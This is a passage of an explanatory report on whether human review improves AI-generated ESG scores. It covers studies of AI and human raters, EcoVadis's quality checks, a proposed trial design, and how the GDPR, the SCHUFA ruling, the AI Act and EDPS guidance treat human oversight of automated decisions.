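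Suppose 20% of the figures in a set of sustainability reports are false. The AI and the reviewer each copy 95% of figures correctly, and they never make the same copying mistake. The AI's figure alone is true 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80). If the reviewer reads the page independently and gets the same figure, the chance that it is true rises to 80%. More readers can't raise it further because they all depend on the same page, but checking the figure against separate evidence, such as an electricity bill, could.

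Agreement is weaker still if the reviewer saw the AI's figure first, since she may have anchored on it.

In *AI-Driven Evaluation of Environmental, Social, and Governance Disclosures*, Ade-Ibijola and Sukhari (2026) compared human and AI scoring at the University of Johannesburg. They built a prototype that collects material from company reports, websites and social media and scores it. They then ran what they call a Turing test to see whether people would give the same ESG scores as the tool, and found the scores were similar.

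That suggests a company might get much the same scores from the tool for less work. It doesn't show that the scores were right, because the experiment compared the tool's scores with people's scores, not with an independent answer. People also didn't review the tool's scores, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

*ESGLens* has a related weakness. It evaluates an AI's ratings by how closely they match those of LSEG, the company that now owns Refinitiv's ratings. Because raters' grades correlate weakly, a model could match LSEG perfectly and still disagree with MSCI, so the match would show only that the model can imitate one rater.

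### A classroom exercise with ChatGPT

Reviewers may also find a well-written report more convincing than it deserves. *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (White, 2026), first published on the news site Newsroom on 15 June 2026, describes an exercise at the University of Auckland. Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers had postgraduate students use ChatGPT to write a chief executive's sustainability statement for an imaginary forestry company. Dimes mixed the results with three real corporate reports and gave them to other students, who did not know which were which.

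The students found the ChatGPT versions more credible and were more inclined to invest in the companies they described. The students were studying accounting and sustainability reporting and had learned about greenwashing, the practice of making a company look greener than it is. A greenwashing detection tool rated the ChatGPT texts worse than the real ones.

This is weak evidence about professional reviewers. There were only three real reports, and the students had nothing to lose by being wrong. More importantly, only the real companies had problems to admit, so the students may have preferred good news to bad, whoever wrote it. White also reports that the statements students had edited were no better than ChatGPT's first drafts. But de Villiers says most students simply took the first output, so the exercise is little evidence of what careful editing could do.

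*The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*, which appears to be the journal version, warns against over-reliance on AI in sustainability reporting. Other work also focuses on impressions, including *How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports*, in which Brune and Hinsberger ran an online experiment with 96 people on how they perceive reports written with different amounts of AI. Testing whether readers can spot false claims is a separate task that would require reports with known errors.

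Still, the Auckland exercise gives a reason to ask reviewers whether a meter reading supports a report's emissions figure, which is safer than asking whether the report seems credible.

### Can experts create the right answer?

Cai and colleagues propose that AI and human experts work together to build a reference dataset for each company that anyone could use to test a rating method. In their framework, STRIDE sets criteria for building the dataset and gives it a trust score. SR-Delta applies a rater's own method to the dataset and compares the result with the rater's published grade. Since the method stays the same, any difference should come from the data.

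In a test on Luxshare, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, three AI agents produced values for 527 metrics using only the company's 2024 sustainability report. One expert with more than five years' experience then annotated all 527, and these annotations became the reference. People intervened in 56 records during the process, for example to add data or correct outputs.

The comparison with MSCI produced two main disagreements. MSCI deducted 1.2 points over the disclosure of executive pay, although Luxshare had published a total. MSCI's rule can be read as requiring only a total or also a breakdown into salary, bonuses and so on. MSCI also gave Luxshare 6.1 for chemical safety, but Cai and colleagues thought 5 to 5.5 more defensible because the company had no published plan for phasing out hazardous substances.

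The pay example shows that an outside check can be useful, since it exposed an ambiguous rule. But some of the differences may come from the information each side had. The MSCI rating ran from November 2023 to May 2024, so MSCI could not have read the report, which covered the whole of 2024.

A deeper problem with using experts as the reference is that they can agree and still be wrong. If ten experts agreed that Luxshare had disclosed enough about pay, their shared answer would help test whether AI systems are consistent. But MSCI might mean something else by its rule, and all ten experts would have relied on the company's own account of what it paid.

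The STRIDE trust score does little to guard against this. In the case study, with equal weights, it works like this:

trust = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = (credibility + reliability + collaboration − self-interest) ÷ 4

Part of the reliability term is meant to measure the quality of the reference answers. However, the formula adds the spread in agreement between the AI agents and the expert, and among the agents, so more disagreement produces a higher score. For Luxshare this part came to 1.17, above the reliability scale's intended maximum of 1. Perfect agreement would have given 0.5. The self-interest term has a similar fault, because it rises, and so lowers trust, when the people who build the dataset and those who evaluate it have properly separate roles. Luxshare also got almost full marks as an exemplary source because its own report listed 18 awards.

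The final trust score was 0.56. With these weights, scores can range only from about 0.44 for the worst possible dataset to about 0.68 for a perfect one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method yet for setting the weights or deciding what score is good enough, and that nobody has tested the framework at scale. Holding a rater's method constant while changing the data is a good idea, and it doesn't depend on the trust score.

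### What EcoVadis says about its own checks

Raters employ analysts to catch errors, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the raters' own accounts of how well this works. EcoVadis states that every rating goes through document analysis, scoring and a final validation, and that analysts use a checklist at each stage. They use a plagiarism tool to help find documents that a company wrote only to improve its rating. EcoVadis adds on its page about AI that at least two analysts evaluate each assessment and that its experts validate "every AI insight".

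Its own descriptions suggest that last promise is too broad. Between assessments, AI models update the labels that show how reliable a supplier's carbon data are. The news-monitoring tool also adds stories to a supplier's scorecard immediately, and analysts verify them later, when the supplier renews its rating. Only stories about severe controversies can change the score, but a buyer may see a story before any analyst has.

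EcoVadis also says it audits 1% of published scorecards every month and holds yearly exercises to see whether different analysts reach the same result. Neither its methodology document nor its AI page gives the results of these checks or any error rate. With more than 6,000 scorecards a month, 1% would be about 60 audits, or 720 a year. If the auditors chose scorecards at random and found mistakes in 10% of them, a year of audits would let EcoVadis estimate the true rate to within about two percentage points. Buyers would learn more from a published error rate than from the number of analysts.

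Even a published rate would need careful reading, because the audits check whether analysts followed the guidelines. A scorecard based on a false but properly formatted document could pass.

### Checking a score and assuring the data

In independent assurance, an outside auditor tests a sample of the fuel invoices and meter readings behind a company's published emissions, checks whether the company has included all its sites, and gives an opinion on the figures. The opinion may be limited, meaning that the auditor found no sign of a serious misstatement, or firmer and based on more testing.

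An auditor might discover the gasket maker's second factory and correct the total to 4,000 tonnes. But the audit would finish before the rater's AI read the report, so it couldn't prevent the AI from recording 4 tonnes. The purchasing manager could catch that error by looking at the page, though she would still need the audit to find the second factory.

Much ESG data has no such assurance. EcoVadis encourages companies to send documents that a third party has verified and gives more credit for them, but does not require this for all data. Dimes told White that auditing of sustainability reports is still "nascent" compared with that of financial reports. Where an assurance statement exists, a reviewer should check what it covers, because it may apply to the company's own emissions and leave out those of its suppliers, which are usually much larger.

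### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of human review of AI-made ESG scores. The closest is *Processing GHG emissions disclosures* (Wagner, 2025), a field experiment registered at LMU Munich. More than 120 participants were to study the reports of four European firms in the same industry, spending up to 30 minutes collecting figures and notes. They would then answer five questions about the firms' emissions and targets using only what they had written down, and repeat the task for another industry.

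Half the participants, chosen at random, would have an AI tool that retrieves information from the reports. Separately, half would see reports for 2022 and half would see reports for 2024, by which time a European law had standardised how companies present the information. Wagner planned to measure how long people took and how many questions they got right. Participants would also rank the firms before and after, which could show whether the tool makes people's judgements more similar.

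The results do not appear to be public. Goethe University Frankfurt's *These are past Research Seminar events* lists a talk by Wagner in February 2026 on AI, standardisation and the cost of processing sustainability reports. The results should show whether AI helps people find what a report contains, but they won't show whether people can correct a wrong AI-generated score or whether the reports are true.

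A trial of that would need companies for which somebody has already established the facts. A large buyer or a rater could choose 100 companies whose energy bills and site lists auditors have checked, and have an AI system score each one from its public report. The organisers would keep the AI's own errors and add some known ones, such as wrong units, missing sites and stories about the wrong firm. They would then assign analysts at random to four groups:

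| | Sees the score from the start | Judges first, then sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Has only the company's report | Group A | Group B |
| Also has bills, site lists and court records | Group C | Group D |

A fifth group would score the companies without AI. Comparing each group's scores with the unreviewed AI scores would show whether any group did better than the AI alone. Comparing groups A and C, and groups B and D, would show how much the results depend on having evidence from outside the company.

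The trial would mainly measure the share of wrong facts analysts corrected and the share of correct facts they changed. If one group corrected 40% of the wrong facts and another 55%, the trial would need about 170 wrong facts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten wrong facts per analyst, that is 17 analysts per group, but twice as many would be safer because an analyst who overlooks one missing site will probably overlook the next.

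The organisers would have to fix the weights in advance, so that only a change in the facts could change a grade. In a separate task, they could let the analysts choose their own weights and check whether each analyst applied them consistently across companies.

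## What laws and supervisors require of human review

Some organisations have to provide human review whether or not it makes their decisions more accurate. In the European Union, the two most important laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions about people that software makes alone, and the AI Act, which requires companies that supply certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. A company with a bad ESG score gets little help from either law, because the relevant rules mostly protect individuals.

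### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must still have safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put their side and to contest the decision.

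The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign each refusal. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed were wrong.

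SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its method, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The answer depended on three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, and the CJEU read that word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Second, the decision had to be solely automated, and everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision had to affect the person significantly, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases.

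The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, perhaps nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards. German law allows lenders to use such scores under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court doubted whether the law properly authorised agencies to produce them.

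The ruling rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so how far a bank's staff defer to a score can determine which duties fall on the company that produced it. The CJEU set no percentage, but a score clearly plays a determining role if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off, and that is much harder to argue if it refuses 60. The legal test concerns influence, not error, so a bank may draw strongly on a score without over-relying on it, for example if all 98 refused applicants would have defaulted.

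The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the EU's digital rules. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text among member states that appeared to remove those amendments (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains, and the existing Article 22 applies until a new text becomes law.

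### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses on a fixed list, such as selecting job applicants, setting people's credit scores and assessing whether someone will reoffend. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The supplier must provide the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are invented.

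| The overseer must be able to | Example for a recruiter with a hiring score |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions | She knows that it handles career breaks badly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a score without looking for other evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" is a percentage or a rank |
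| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone with a low score |
| Interrupt the system | She can halt automatic rejections if something goes wrong |

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 14 requires that the system enable an overseer to remain aware of automation bias, but not that she resist it or catch a minimum number of errors. Awareness is a weak safeguard if it doesn't change behaviour, and the on-screen warnings in the Google DeepMind experiments didn't prevent over-reliance.

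The duty also falls mainly on the supplier, which can't control an employer's workloads or targets. A recruiter with 200 applications to clear by Friday may understand automation bias and still accept the scores without checking them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce.

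These duties are not yet in force for the uses on the list. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management.

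Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission explains in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, that classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A supplier can claim an exemption for a system that only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, among other cases. But the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *High-risk AI systems* that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a model that scores applicants on their likely performance at work would be hard to exempt.

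Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automation, so a decision can fall outside it if a person really makes that decision. The AI Act makes having such a person one of its obligations, and meeting that obligation does not remove the others.

### Why most company ESG scores fall outside

Article 22 protects people, so the gasket maker, as a company, can't invoke the right that OQ invoked. This holds even if a purchasing department rejects the firm on an ESG score alone, though doing so may be unwise.

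The AI Act leads to much the same result. Its list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and rating a company's sustainability isn't on it. Where a listed use refers to "natural persons" (people, not companies), the European Commission's draft excludes systems intended to assess only companies, such as a model that judges a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet. Even if the owner personally backs the loan, the draft treats the company as the main beneficiary and leaves the system outside the credit-scoring category.

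The rule is harder to apply to small suppliers. Under the draft guidelines, sole traders and other self-employed people count as natural persons, even in their business activities. But in the example that follows, a system that scores the credit of someone whose small business has no separate legal identity falls outside the rule if it uses only business data. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since a sole trader's business data are data about what one person does. Anyone supplying such a system would be rash to rely on the example before the Commission publishes a final version.

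| What the score rates | Can GDPR Article 22 apply? | Will AI Act Article 14 apply from December 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's credit | Yes, if lenders draw strongly on the score | Yes |
| A job applicant | Yes, if the score in effect decides | Usually |
| A limited company's credit | No | No |
| A limited company's ESG performance | No | No |
| A self-employed supplier's ESG performance | Possibly, if losing the contract affects them significantly | Only if the system is for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit |

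The last row could matter to a company that hires freelance designers and assesses them with the same supplier software it uses for factories. A system intended for both people and companies isn't exempt from the Act just because most of its subjects are companies. The software would still have to serve a listed purpose, and selecting a freelancer for work is much closer to one than grading a factory is.

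An ESG score may also draw on personal data, such as a news report about bribery by a named director. The GDPR's general rules, including the accuracy requirement, then apply to that information, but the company's grade is still not a decision about the director.

### Rules for the raters

Other laws deal with ESG raters directly. The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation (2024/3005) makes the European Securities and Markets Authority their supervisor and requires them to disclose information about their methods. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority recently announced that it would regulate ESG raters for the first time, according to *Why regulating ESG ratings was overdue* (Cash, 2026). Cash thinks the regulator has balanced tighter oversight with leaving the market room to grow.

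Disclosure helps with some problems more than others. If a rater publishes its weights, a buyer can see that emissions count for 70% of a grade and decide whether she agrees, but she can't see that the AI read "thousand tonnes" as "tonnes" for one supplier.

### What would make oversight meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a more demanding form of human review than Article 14 does. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality. The document is technical guidance, not an interpretation of the law.

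Taken literally, the definition resembles the break-even condition, and most of the bail judges described earlier would not meet it. But the EDPS also counts fairness and preventing harm as improvements, so a reviewer could meet the definition on those grounds without raising average accuracy.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) draws on work by Sterz and others to list four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. The cases the EDPS describes show how oversight can fail when an organisation meets only some of these conditions.

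Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had declared and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many approved notices without a proper review. Better information on the screen would probably not have improved these reviews much, because managers wanted more notices.

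Intentions are the hardest of the four to arrange. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others with recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI's recommendations than the other's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on cheap supplies may likewise notice errors that make a cheap supplier look bad but overlook those that make it look good.

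Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that organisations presume the system is making the decisions and design oversight on that basis. This is a useful precaution because it stops organisations from treating a signature as a safeguard. The EDPS also recommends regular outside audits of both staff and software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for predicting domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the tool's assessment in 95% of cases. An acceptance rate alone cannot establish over-reliance, but this one is a reason to investigate further.

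### Can a reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

The legal scholar Ben Green goes further in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green cites evidence that people often fail to catch an algorithm's errors, and argues that a rule requiring human oversight may therefore not provide the intended protection. Worse, the rule can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend letting the tool decide alone can point to the official who makes the final decision. That official may also take the blame when something goes wrong.

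The Zurich experiment offers some support for this, since being able to adjust predictions made people more willing to use the algorithm but no more accurate. The EDPS shares the concern and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Watson's suppliers assumed that doctors would catch the mistakes, but many doctors didn't have enough time, or understand the system well enough, to challenge it.

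Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. This approach fits the evidence on overrides better than a general duty to have a person present, because whether review helps varies so much between workplaces. For example, a rule based only on the bail courts would not have reflected the benefits of review in Colorado's child-protection teams.

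The proposal has drawbacks. A small council may not be able to run a proper test before it buys software, and a pilot can miss problems that appear only after months of use. A purchasing department also has no electorate to consult, but it could still adopt half of the proposal by refusing to use a supplier score until somebody has measured how often its buyers correct errors in the score and how often they introduce them.

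In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, also questioned the use of a "human in the loop" to govern AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. On that view, having a junior employee approve a credit model's output doesn't deal with the model's risk. Someone senior at the bank still has to answer for choosing the model, setting the cut-off and deciding how much time the employee gets per case.

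### Review as a way to contest a decision

Green's criticism applies most strongly to routine checking, where a reviewer looks at every score and usually has no information that the model lacked. It applies less to reviews that begin with a complaint, because the person affected often has such information.

Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants and refuses 1,000, including 40 whose files wrongly contain somebody else's unpaid debt. An employee who rereads the files will see the same debts and probably confirm the refusals. If the applicants can see the entries and object, and 25 of the 40 succeed, the lender's accuracy rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, which an experiment might not detect. But 25 people get a fair answer to their loan applications, and the lender learns that its system is mixing up files.

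The right to contest a decision can be worth having even when the decision stands. A refused applicant finds out the reason, can check whether the lender followed its own rules, and knows whom to take to court if it didn't. OQ couldn't do much of this while SCHUFA kept its inputs secret and said the lender was responsible for the decision. A reviewer on appeal needs access to the underlying data and the power to change the result, because a reviewer without them can only repeat the score.

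The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Naming a reviewer for each case makes it clear who approved the decision, but the reviewer didn't choose the model or set the workload. An organisation that wants to learn from a wrongful refusal should also find out who made those choices.

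Green's main objection still applies, since an appeals desk can make a bad tool look respectable just as a reviewer can. Appeals also leave the work of finding errors to the people the tool has harmed. Some won't know that a score was involved, and others won't have the time or confidence to complain. In the example, the 15 applicants who didn't object are still without a loan. An appeals route therefore can't replace testing the tool and auditing a random sample of its decisions. But as the EDPS points out, audits usually find harm after it has happened, and they don't help people whose cases aren't in the sample.

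For ESG scores, this argument for review may be stronger than the one based on accuracy. A supplier that loses a contract because emissions count for 70% of its grade can reasonably ask who chose that weight and why, even though no reviewer can show that the weight is right. The gasket maker has no right to an answer under Article 22, but a buyer could grant that right in the tender rules by showing each supplier the facts behind its grade, allowing two weeks for corrections and naming a manager who must reply with reasons.

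That would catch some mistakes that a purchasing department can't find by itself, but only those that make the supplier look worse. A supplier will quickly object if the database doubles its emissions, but it has much less reason to mention that the score leaves out its second factory.
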